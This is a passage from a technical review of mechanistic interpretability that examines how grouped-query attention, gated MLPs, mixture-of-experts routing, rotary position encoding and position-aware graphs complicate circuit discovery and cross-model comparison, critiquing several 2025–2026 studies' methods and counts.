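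This is decent evidence that single-head patching can understate a group's effect, but weaker evidence about the role of shared keys. The researchers patched the heads' outputs, which are separate in both graphs, and did not patch the stored keys. Heads that share no keys or values can also compensate for one another, as the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit do. Patching random sets of four heads from the same layer would help show whether sharing a key makes heads more interchangeable.

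The researchers patched stored keys in Gemma-2-9B, where two query heads share each key. The corrupted prompt swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged but should mislead any head that uses keys to find the rule. The keys with strong effects were key 4 in layer 17, key 5 in layer 19, key 2 in layer 22 and key 6 in layer 23. Because the heads share keys, the key patch alone could not identify which head in each pair was responsible. The researchers matched the keys to heads 9, 11, 5 and 12, respectively. Three of these heads had already stood out when the researchers patched queries, which are separate for each head.

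Comparing components by index could also go wrong because the paper uses the label (23,6) for both stored key 6 and query head 6 in layer 23. Both are in the circuit, but the key serves query heads 12 and 13, while query head 6 moves information about the rule to the last position.

### Key-value heads as senders

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how models choose between singular and plural pronouns. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model should prefer "them". The corrupted prompt replaces "sister" with "bike", which makes "her" the better choice. They patched Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and GPT2-medium. The two Qwen models have 16 query heads and eight key-value heads per layer, while GPT2-medium has 16 of each.

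In Qwen3-1.7B, heads 12 and 13 of layer 23 had the strongest effect on the choice. By the usual numbering, these two heads share a key and a value. Patching the query at the last position made no difference, but patching the key or the value at the word "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them". The finding is therefore about their shared key and value, and counting it as separate evidence for each head would be misleading.

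Dang and colleagues then looked for earlier components that affect this value, and they treated key-value heads as the senders too. Several in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 had a direct effect. But a key-value head's values reach the residual stream only through the query heads that use it, each with its own attention pattern and output matrix. To find out what information arrives, they had to examine the attention patterns of the query heads attached to each key-value head. They singled out head 9 in layer 17, which attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister".

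In the grouped graph above, query heads share only read inputs, and each is still a separate sender. If key-value heads are the senders, the outgoing edges merge as well, so each sender stands for two heads in Qwen3-1.7B and one in GPT2-medium. Dang and colleagues report that the circuit generalizes to GPT2-medium, citing similar attention patterns. Their claim is about what the heads do and doesn't depend on how the senders are grouped, although a count of shared edges would.

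### Counting ablations in Pythia and Qwen2.5

The choice of unit matters most when a researcher compares a model that shares keys with one that doesn't. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with multi-head attention to three Qwen2.5 models with grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, always taking the most damaging one next, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80 percent of the model's performance. On IOI, it took one removal in the Qwen models and two to five in the Pythia models. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into one or two heads.

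But by his own account, removing one key-value head disables every query head that uses it. The last column of the table converts the removals into query heads, assuming each removal in Qwen takes out one full group.

| Model | Query heads per group | Removals for 80% damage on IOI | Query heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
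| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The order reverses under this count. The list of top heads supports the assumption. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five heads with the highest IOI scores are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all in the group of heads 6 to 11. In the other two Qwen models, the top five also fall within a single group. This is what one would expect if Venkatesh had scored the same removal several times under different head numbers.

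The results on factual recall are more convincing because the gap remains large when counted in heads. On facts that all models in a family knew, Pythia-1.4B needed 50 removals (50 heads) and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed one (six heads). The difference may still have causes other than grouping. Venkatesh notes that the families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models trained with and without grouping would isolate the effect. A fairer test on the existing models would remove the outputs of query heads, one head at a time, in both families.

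### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reduce cache memory in another way. At each position, the layer compresses the residual stream into one short vector and stores it. Each head computes its own key and value from this vector with its own matrices, except for a small part of the key, which carries the position and is shared by all heads. The heads have different keys and values, as in GPT-2, but all the information they receive about the content of earlier tokens passes through the same compressed vectors.

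A researcher can draw one edge from each sender into the compressed vector, or copy the vector and draw separate edges into each head's key and value. The copies now separate keys from values as well as heads from each other, so patching a single copy moves the keys and values further from any combination the stored vector could produce. By the same chain-rule argument, the EAP scores of a sender's edges into all the copies add up to the score of its edge into the compressed vector.

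## Gated MLPs and the choice between whole blocks and neurons

The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that share keys between heads also have a different kind of MLP from GPT-2. GPT-2's MLP computes

W_out act(W_in x)

where x is the vector it reads from the residual stream and act is the nonlinear function. The result of act(W_in x) is a list of hidden values, longer than x. A gated MLP computes

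W_out (act(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. (Both formulas omit constant terms.) Each hidden value is now the product of two numbers, a gate value and an up value, that come from the same x. A neuron is one entry of the hidden list, together with the weights that feed it and the weights that carry its value back to the stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, and Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336.

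### Three graphs of one MLP

The merged graph treats the gated MLP as one node with one read input, like GPT-2's MLP. All the edge counts for Llama and Qwen above assume this graph. The split graph keeps one node but gives it separate gate and up inputs, much as a head has separate query and key inputs. A search can then test whether an earlier component affects the gate values, the up values or both. The neuron graph has one node per neuron, each with two read inputs in a gated MLP.

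| How the graph draws the MLP | Edges ending in MLPs, GPT-2 small | Edges ending in MLPs, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1,014 | 17,424 |
| Split | no gate to split off | 34,848 |
| One node per neuron | 626 million | 204 billion |

Splitting adds only about 2 percent to the edge count of Llama's grouped graph. Using individual neurons as nodes multiplies the count so much that no one can search the full graph edge by edge. Tan and colleagues cite this as a drawback of neuron-level graphs, which they say can exceed billions of edges even for a fairly small language model. Researchers who work with neurons either choose nodes and ignore edges, or first choose a few hundred or thousand neurons and then score the edges among them.

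### Why the product matters

Take one gated neuron with hidden value h = g × u, where g is the gate value after the activation function and u is the up value. Suppose that g and u are both 1 on the clean prompt, and that patching one sender adds 1 to each. If the researcher patches only the gate input, h goes from 1 to 2. Patching only the up input has the same effect. Patching both takes h to 2 × 2 = 4, a change of 3, while the separate effects add up to 2. In general,

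change in h = uΔg + gΔu + ΔgΔu

and the last term belongs to neither input alone. It matters most when the change is large. If the sender adds 0.1 instead of 1, the separate effects sum to 0.2 and the joint effect is 0.21.

A direct patch in the merged graph gives the correct answer of 3, because it changes both inputs together. EAP gives 2 in either graph, since first-order scores add up here as they do for shared keys. If g and u move in a straight line between the two prompts, EAP-IG with five points gives each input a score of 1.4, for a total of 2.8. But 1.4 is not the effect of patching either input alone, because EAP-IG divides most of the interaction equally between them. Its scores in the split graph are therefore poor evidence about which input a sender uses.

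The same problem arises between two senders. For two edges into the same read input, Tan and colleagues derive an approximate interaction term like the one for shared keys,

Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two messages and Q holds the second derivatives of the task measure with respect to that input. A plain neuron with a ReLU activation, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones, adds nothing to Q unless a change crosses zero. GPT-2's activation function is similar but curves smoothly near zero. In a gated neuron, the product itself adds to Q wherever the gate is open. Single-edge scores should therefore miss more in gated models, although the size of the gap would have to be measured.

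The product also causes double counting when a researcher has no corrupted prompt and compares each activation with zero. Multiplying g by the gradient of h with respect to g gives gu, and doing the same for u gives gu again, so the total is 2h instead of h. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by halving the gradient at every such product. Without the correction, a path through ten gated MLPs would score 1,024 times too high.

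The halving is part of relevance patching (RelP), a relative of EAP that computes gradients while holding attention patterns, rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of the activation function constant. Halving is exact for a comparison with zero, but not for a patch between two prompts. In the example above, it gives a change of 1 instead of 3. This inaccuracy does not seem to hurt the ranking of components much. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, RelP and EAP both had an average error of 0.08 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

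### What a neuron reads and writes

A GPT-2 neuron has one read vector, a row of W_in, and one write vector, a column of W_out. It measures how strongly the read vector is present in the residual stream and adds the write vector in proportion. Its activation function barely goes below zero, so a strongly active neuron always changes the stream in the same direction.

A gated neuron has two read vectors, one from W_gate and one from W_up, and one write vector. The gate value is almost never far below zero, but the up value can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its write vector on one prompt and subtract it on another. For example, Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B whose activation is strongly positive on the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. They label neurons with a plus or minus sign and give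 each sign its own description.

The sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary, because reversing both the up vector and the write vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). Two models could therefore compute the same function with opposite signs on every neuron. Attribution scores would not be affected, because the change in activation and its gradient reverse together, but "active on plural nouns, positive" in one model could correspond to "active on plural nouns, negative" in the other. A researcher could fix the sign by requiring the up vector to point roughly the same way as the gate vector, but Gerstner and Schütze find that these vectors are close to perpendicular in most neurons, so tiny differences would often decide the sign.

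A gated neuron can strengthen a direction when that direction is present and strengthen the opposite direction when the opposite is present. GPT-2 would need about two neurons to do this, which makes it hard to pair GPT-2 neurons with gated neurons one to one. It is also unclear which of a gated neuron's two read vectors corresponds to the single read vector of a GPT-2 neuron. The gate vector is the closer match for determining when the neuron becomes active, and the up vector is the closer match for determining the sign of its activation.

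Gerstner and Schütze compare what neurons read with what they write in 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They measure the cosine between vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. An enrichment neuron writes roughly the direction it reads, and a depletion neuron writes roughly the opposite direction. In the conditional versions of these types, the up and write vectors lie along roughly the same line but the gate vector points in a different direction, so the gate acts as a separate condition. A neuron's arbitrary sign affects its activation but not the cosine between its up and write vectors, so the cosine is a better basis for matching neurons.

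In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons write to a direction they also read, if the cutoff is an absolute cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two directions. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Across all 12 models, the typical neuron tends towards enrichment in the early and middle layers and towards depletion in the final layers.

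GPT-2 shows a different pattern. Gerstner and Schütze cite earlier work that found depletion-type neurons mostly in its early layers. They also cite work on OPT, another older model without gates, that found early neurons suppressing the tokens they detect. They conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure. The agreement among 12 gated models is good evidence for a common pattern, but the contrast is based on two older models, which other researchers studied with different methods. The difference could also come from training rather than gating.

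Weights alone can also mislead researchers about a neuron's role. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. A researcher who looked only at the strongest positive examples would take it for a neuron that suppresses "when". Gerstner and Schütze chose their six main case studies partly because they expected these neurons to be interpretable, and all six are in the last few layers.

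### Hidden neurons and output coordinates

Some earlier circuit work also used single numbers from the MLP as nodes, but took them from its output vector, after W_out. Arora and colleagues argue that this choice made neurons look worse than they are. The activation function and the gate act on each hidden value separately, which gives the hidden vector natural axes. W_out then mixes the hidden values, and the architecture gives its output no preferred axes.

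They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using four sentence templates. For each template, they scored nodes on 300 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, kept the highest-scoring nodes, and evaluated the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value. Besides faithfulness, they measured what remained when they removed only the circuit, which should be close to nothing.

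Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries with the same performance. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, close to what learned features achieved. This count includes a neuron once for each token position where it matters, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. The factor of about 100 also held in Gemma-2-2B, and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern.

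The circuits are much less compact when Arora and colleagues count edges instead of nodes, so "sparse" in the paper's title refers to the node count. They scored the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80 percent faithfulness, three times the number of edges in the whole component graph of GPT-2 small.

Arora and colleagues also looked for the steps that the instruction-tuned version of the model uses to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons for this prompt. They sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that other researchers had found in a different model by replacing its MLPs with transcoders. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the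 six groups.

This is an encouraging example of comparing models by role when their nodes have nothing in common. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers knew the earlier groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. They got firmer evidence by changing the activation of a single neuron, which switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

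### Pruning blocks and neurons together

A researcher does not have to choose one granularity in advance. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, search GPT-2 small at several levels at once. They attach a number m between 0 and 1 to every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron, as well as to the output entries of each MLP. The node then passes on

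m × (clean activation) + (1 − m) × (corrupted activation)

Training adjusts all these numbers together, rewarding predictions close to the full model's and penalizing nodes that stay on. At the end, each m becomes 0 or 1, and switching off a block also switches off everything inside it.

The tasks were IOI, choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name, and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one.

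| Kept in GPT-2 small | IOI | Pronouns | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks, of 12 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Neurons, of 36,864 | 24,564 | 1,333 | 4,570 |
| Share of neurons kept inside those blocks | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| Attention heads, of 144 | 21 | 37 | 28 |

(The IOI neuron count comes from adding up the layers. The paper's summary lists 12,300 as active, but that is the number removed.)

The pronoun circuit's logit difference in favor of the right pronoun was 2.615, close to the full model's 2.620, although the circuit kept only one in seven neurons in its three remaining MLP blocks. A component-level search would have included all of each block. The neuron-level graph makes less difference on IOI, because most neurons in every block stay in the circuit.

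Haider and colleagues conclude that the hidden layer of an MLP can be pruned much further than its output entries. This fits the argument for hidden neurons above, but their penalties favored this result, with a weight of 5.0 for hidden neurons and 1.5 for output entries. The weights for whole blocks were lower still, at 0.1 and 0.2, so whether a circuit looks small at a given level depends partly on these weights.

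Because the method has no edges, it needed only about 6 GB of memory, compared with 33 GB for Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning and 73 GB for EAP. But Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting list of nodes does not show which nodes pass information to which. In a gated model, the mask could go on the product h, which would give one mask per neuron as in GPT-2, or on the gate and up values separately.

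### The same tasks at two granularities

Li and Subramani (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the choice of unit changes the answer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they ran the same search on components and on neurons. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

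For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all nodes with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these single-example circuits. They then measured how much of a single example's circuit the task circuit covers on average, and tested whether zeroing the task circuit hurts performance on its own task more than zeroing the other tasks' circuits does.

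| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit rather than another's (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were stable from example to example but hardly specific to a task. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared nodes. Neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied from example to example. Their overlap between tasks never exceeded 0.19, except between the two parts of ARC, where it ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Replacing removed activations with averages instead of zeros left these conclusions unchanged.

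Arithmetic explains part of the component result. Gemma-2-2B has only 234 components, so 10 percent is about 24 nodes, and nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 24 of them have an overlap of at least 0.85, whatever the tasks. MLP blocks tend to rank high because each one combines thousands of neurons. In EAP, a block's score is exactly the sum of its neurons' scores, so a block can rank near the top even if none of its neurons stands out.

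The same effect makes model families appear to differ. On addition with EAP-IG, the circuit for an average example in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B contains nearly as many MLP blocks as it can hold.

| Model | Heads and MLP blocks in the graph | Nodes in 10 percent | MLP blocks chosen | MLP share of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 and 26 | 24 | 23.7 | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 and 28 | 70 | 28.0 | 40% |
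| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 and 36 | 119 | 35.1 | 30% |

The last column mostly reflects how many heads each model has, so it doesn't show that Gemma does addition with MLPs while Qwen relies more on attention. After the search selects the MLP blocks, it fills the remaining places with heads, and Gemma has no places left. Addition is the extreme case, since on the hard part of ARC the average Llama circuit contains 17 of the 28 MLP blocks.

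Small sets drawn from a large pool rarely share many members, so the low overlap between neuron circuits should also be compared with chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the addition circuit shares an average of 25 neurons with the circuit of another task, while random sets of the same sizes would share about nine. This suggests that tasks share some components at the neuron level too, but these are a small part of either circuit.

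Neuron circuits might be unstable partly because they are so large. Ten percent of Gemma's neurons is about 24,000 per example, while Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for subject-verb agreement in a larger model. Most of the 24,000 may contribute very little, and their ranks could change by chance from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried 1 percent, or about 2,400 neurons, and still found much less reuse among neurons than among components. A test with the top few hundred neurons would be more informative.

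Besides being finer-grained, the neuron graph contains no attention heads. This probably explains why removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. The hand-traced IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists of heads, so a graph without heads cannot contain it. To isolate the effect of granularity, a researcher could keep the heads as nodes in both graphs and split only the MLPs into neurons.

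The scoring method mattered as much as the unit. For the same model and task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Component circuits for two different tasks scored with EAP-IG were more similar than those for one task scored with both methods. Comparing models requires the same scoring method for each model and a second, unrelated task to measure how much any two circuits would overlap.

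Li and Subramani found that the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head attends mainly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to the words that matter for each task. Finding such components in two models' circuits would be weak evidence that the models solve a particular task in the same way.

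### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026) describes the standard router as a linear map that scores the experts from the token's current vector and selects the top k. Only the selected experts run, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs. With eight experts and two selected per token, each layer has 28 possible pairs.

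The set of active MLP nodes therefore varies between prompts and between positions in the same prompt, and it depends on context as well as on the token. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with very small experts, each a rank-1 matrix, identical tokens go through 86 percent different experts depending on the context. Expert-level circuits could vary from example to example even if the model followed the same overall steps each time.

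This complicates patching. Suppose the router selects experts 2 and 5 for a name in the clean prompt, and experts 2 and 7 for its replacement in the corrupted prompt. Expert 5 has no corrupted output, because it never ran on that prompt. The researcher can set its output to zero, as the model in effect does, or run it on an input the router would not have sent to it. Patching in expert 7's output without removing expert 5's would leave three experts active, whereas the model always uses two.

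Gradient methods also miss changes in which experts the router selects. Selection is discrete, so the gradient only reflects changes in the weights the router gives to the experts already selected. If a sender's main effect is to switch the token from expert 5 to expert 7, EAP can give its edge into the router a score near zero even though patching that edge directly shows a large effect.

The safest graph for comparing a mixture-of-experts model with Llama or GPT-2 merges the router and all the experts of a layer into one MLP node with one read input. That node exists for every token, and patching its input reruns the router, which can change the selected experts. For analysis within mixture-of-experts models, a graph with a node for each expert and a separate read input for the router can show whether a sender changes which experts run or what they compute.

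## Positional schemes, token positions and normalization

Attention by itself ignores word order. A head compares its query with each earlier key, and those comparisons would give the same results if the earlier tokens changed places. Models therefore need positional information, and model families add it in different places. In GPT-2 it reaches the heads through edges of the graph, but in Pythia, Llama and Qwen it is part of the head's own calculation, so a search over edges can't find it.

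### Where position enters

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. In the edge counts above, this sum is one source node. A researcher can split the sum into a token node and a position node, each with an edge to every read input. GPT-2 small has 445 read inputs, so the split raises the count from 32,491 edges to 32,936.

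Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream. Each head cuts its query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, derive the score between a query at position i and a key at position j, which amounts to

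score = Σ qᵢₖ · R((j − i)gₖ) kⱼₖ

The sum runs over the pairs k, R(a) is a rotation by the angle a, and gₖ is the rotation speed of pair k. In the standard version, speeds range from one radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Positions enter the formula only through the offset j − i, so the score doesn't depend on the tokens' absolute positions. The values are not rotated.

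ALiBi, a third scheme, subtracts a penalty from each attention score. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two tokens, with a fixed slope for each head. The same paper describes rotary encoding as the predominant method.

| Scheme | Example | Where position enters | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 | Vector added to the stream | Source node with edges |
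| Rotary | Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen | Rotation of queries and keys | Inside each head |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | Penalty on attention scores | Inside each head |
| None | Some layers of Llama 4 | Whatever earlier layers wrote | Edges from earlier components |

### A previous-token head in two models

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. Many models have such heads, which perform the first step of induction. In induction, a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

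In GPT-2, the head can do this by matching position vectors. The query at position 8 contains some information from position vector 8, the key at position 7 contains some from position vector 7, and the head's matrices give that combination a high score. The graph has one edge from the position node to the head's query and another to its key, and a search can cut either edge.

Barbero and colleagues show how a rotary head gets the same pattern without any positional input. Give every token the same key, and make every query that same vector turned back by one step. The score is then

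score = Σ Aₖ cos(gₖ(i − j − 1))

where Aₖ is the strength of pair k. For the fastest pair, the cosine is 1 at the previous token, 0.54 at the current token and at the token two back, and −0.42 at the token three back. The slowest pair gives nearly 1 everywhere and can't tell neighbors apart. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head (head 8) that stands out for its use of the fast pairs, much as in this construction.

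In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads of this type in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They selected heads that put an average of at least 10 percent of their attention on one fixed offset between zero and four tokens back. In each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the squared size of these heads' queries or keys, so the tokens' content hardly affected them. Most of the heads kept at least half of their attention to the offset when the prompt was 6,000 random tokens. This is good evidence that the rotation produces the pattern, although the 10 percent cutoff also includes heads that put most of their attention elsewhere.

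The edges into such a head's query or key can therefore carry almost the same vector on every prompt. Patching them changes little, so the circuit search drops them. The head still keeps its attention pattern, because the corrupted prompt supplies nearly the same vector.

GPT-2's position edges also disappear, because if the clean and corrupted prompts have the same length, their position vectors are identical and the first factor of the EAP score is zero. Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The search missed components that depend only on position unless the corrupted run also randomized the positional embeddings. Randomizing them in GPT-2 brings its position edges into the circuit, but a rotary model has no corresponding edges. Researchers who do this should report GPT-2's position edges separately and leave them out of any count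 of shared edges.

Replacing activations with zeros also affects rotary models differently from one another. Cheng and colleagues traced the constant direction in first-layer heads to two sources. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings all lean in roughly the same direction, which the heads pick up. In Qwen2.5, the constant direction comes from large bias terms in the query or key. Zeroing the edges from the embedding should therefore flatten the pattern in Gemma and Llama, but much of it could survive in Qwen2.5 because the biases belong to the head.

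Some rotary heads combine position and content. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. The edge into the key carries the information that the token is an apostrophe, and the rotation encodes that it is immediately before the current token. A GPT-2 head with the same behavior would also need positional edges.

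The difference is larger when a task depends on absolute position, such as being the third word. Any head in GPT-2 can read this from the position node through one edge, but a rotary model has to compute it. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found that rotary image models build up absolute position across layers, using the edge of the image as a reference point. Language models have a further cue, since the first token can attend only to itself. In both cases, a head gets the information through other heads, so a rotary model's circuit may contain a chain of components where GPT-2's has a single edge.

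### Layers with no encoding and layers with a window

Some recent models omit rotary encoding from certain layers. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with no positional encoding can't learn a previous-token pattern. Their counterexample uses repeated tokens, which give the head identical keys. Such a head might still learn the pattern deep in a mixed model, because earlier rotary layers may have written positional information into the residual stream. That information would then reach the head through prunable edges, as in GPT-2, but from earlier heads or MLPs.

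In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The component graph stays the same, since every head still has its query, key and value inputs, but the window limits which positions a head can connect. In a prompt of 8,000 tokens, an ordinary head can connect about 32 million pairs of positions, and a head with a 1,024-token window can connect about 7.7 million. Windows of this size make no difference on short prompts like those for IOI. On long prompts, one model may have to pass information through several windowed layers where another uses one head. Code that scores cross-position edges has to apply each layer's window to avoid scoring edges that don't exist.

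### A copy of every node for every token

The graphs so far have one node per component, which represents that component at every token. If a head matters only at the last token, the circuit still includes it at every position. Alternatively, each component can have a separate node at each position.

Conmy and colleagues tested position-specific nodes on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which should continue with "she". They gave five of the tokens their own nodes and grouped the rest. The node with the most incoming edges was the layer-7 MLP at the word "is", which suggests that the model gathers information about Sarah there before it predicts the pronoun. A graph without positions could show that the layer-7 MLP matters, but not at which token.

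Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, extended EAP to graphs of this kind with position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). They argue that ignoring position distorts the ranking of edges in two ways. Scores of opposite sign at different tokens cancel, as they can across heads that share a key, and an edge with small scores at many tokens can outrank one with a large score at a single token. On IOI in GPT-2 small, summing over positions before taking absolute values changed 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges. Applying the same method to different subsets of the prompts changed only 3.9 percent.

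Ordinary edges connect components at the same token. To move between tokens, the graph needs edges that connect a head's copy at an earlier position t′ to the same head's copy at a later position t. PEAP has three for each pair of positions:

- The value edge replaces the value at t′ with its corrupted version and keeps the attention pattern.
- The key edge replaces the key at t′, which changes one attention score and, through the softmax, the weights on all the other tokens.
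- The query edge replaces the query at t, but only in its comparison with the key at t′.

For each edge, PEAP recomputes the head's output at t and scores the edge as

score = (z* − z) · ∇L

where z* is the recomputed output, z is the clean output, and ∇L is the gradient of the task measure with respect to that output. The calculation is exact up to the head's output, including the softmax, and linear only after that. For a value edge, z* − z is the attention weight times the change in the value, mapped through the head's output matrix.

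The graphs are large. On one version of IOI, they average 593,474 edges for GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. A prompt of N tokens in GPT-2 small should have about

32,491N + 432 × N(N + 1)/2

edges, where 432 is three per head and the last factor counts pairs of positions, including each position with itself. This gives 578,608 edges for 16 tokens and 618,443 for 17, on either side of the reported average. The same arithmetic gives about 25.9 million for Llama's ungrouped graph at 16 tokens. The grouped graph would need prompts of about 30 tokens to reach the reported size, so the Llama graph must be the ungrouped one.

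Cross-position edges make up about 10 percent of the GPT-2 graph at this length but 1.6 percent of the Llama graph, because same-position edges grow much faster with the number of layers and heads. A researcher who finds a smaller share of cross-position edges in Llama's circuit should compare that share with these baselines before concluding that Llama moves less information between tokens.

Haklay and colleagues tested the circuits mainly by how often their top prediction matched the full model's. They used IOI, a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B, and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. On all three tasks, the position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits, and on Greater-Than they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this gain probably comes from how edges are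 counted, since an edge in an ordinary circuit is included at every position. For a 12-token prompt, this explains a factor of up to 12, which is less than the reported gap.

The bias task shows a problem with comparing circuits at a single size. The task includes only prompts on which Llama gives the stereotyped wrong answer, but small circuits often gave the right one. Their agreement with the model's bias recovered only as the circuits grew.

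### Spans and tokenizers

To average scores over many prompts, a position has to mean the same thing in each of them, which isn't the case when prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same ordered list of spans, such as "first name", "second name" and "place". They sum the edge scores within each pair of spans, average over prompts, and build the circuit on a graph with one position per span. To test the circuit, they expand each span back into its tokens.

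The choice of spans affects the result. For Greater-Than, people put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) given only the prompts put all four digits in one span, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful. When the prompts also marked the tokens with the largest gradients, the model split the year as people had.

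Comparisons between models need spans even when every prompt follows the same template, because tokenizers divide text differently. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the year 1741 in these prompts into "17" and "41", while Llama-3's splits it into "174" and "1". The token after "year" contains the century in one model and the century and decade in the other, so matching nodes by token position would pair different information. If the tokenizers split a name into different numbers of pieces, every later token would be misaligned too.

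A shared schema can only place span boundaries where both tokenizers have token boundaries. "The whole starting year" works as a span for both models, but "the last two digits" doesn't, because Llama's first token runs across the start of that span. The comparison therefore can't use the finer schema that helped GPT-2.

Spans also can't fix a task whose answer depends on the tokenizer. GPT-2 small answered all the Greater-Than prompts correctly, and Llama-3-8B answered none. The prompts end in a two-digit token, and Llama, which was presumably never trained on two such tokens in a row, outputs whitespace. Its failure doesn't show whether it can order years, and a fair test would require rewritten prompts.

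By default, TransformerLens adds a start-of-text marker to text prompts, except for some models such as BLOOM. Attention heads often attend heavily to the first token, so a missing marker changes how they process the first real word. The marker should be present in both models and have its own span.

Schemas also require spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to separate the IOI prompts that name the indirect object first from those that name it second. They found that on IOI in Llama-3-8B, automatically generated schemas did slightly better than the one people had designed with GPT-2 in mind, and they recommend fitting the schema to the model. But fitting a schema to each model in a comparison would bring back the original problem of graphs drawn by different rules. It seems better to use one shared schema and measure how much faithfulness each model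 loses relative to its own best schema.

### Normalization before a read

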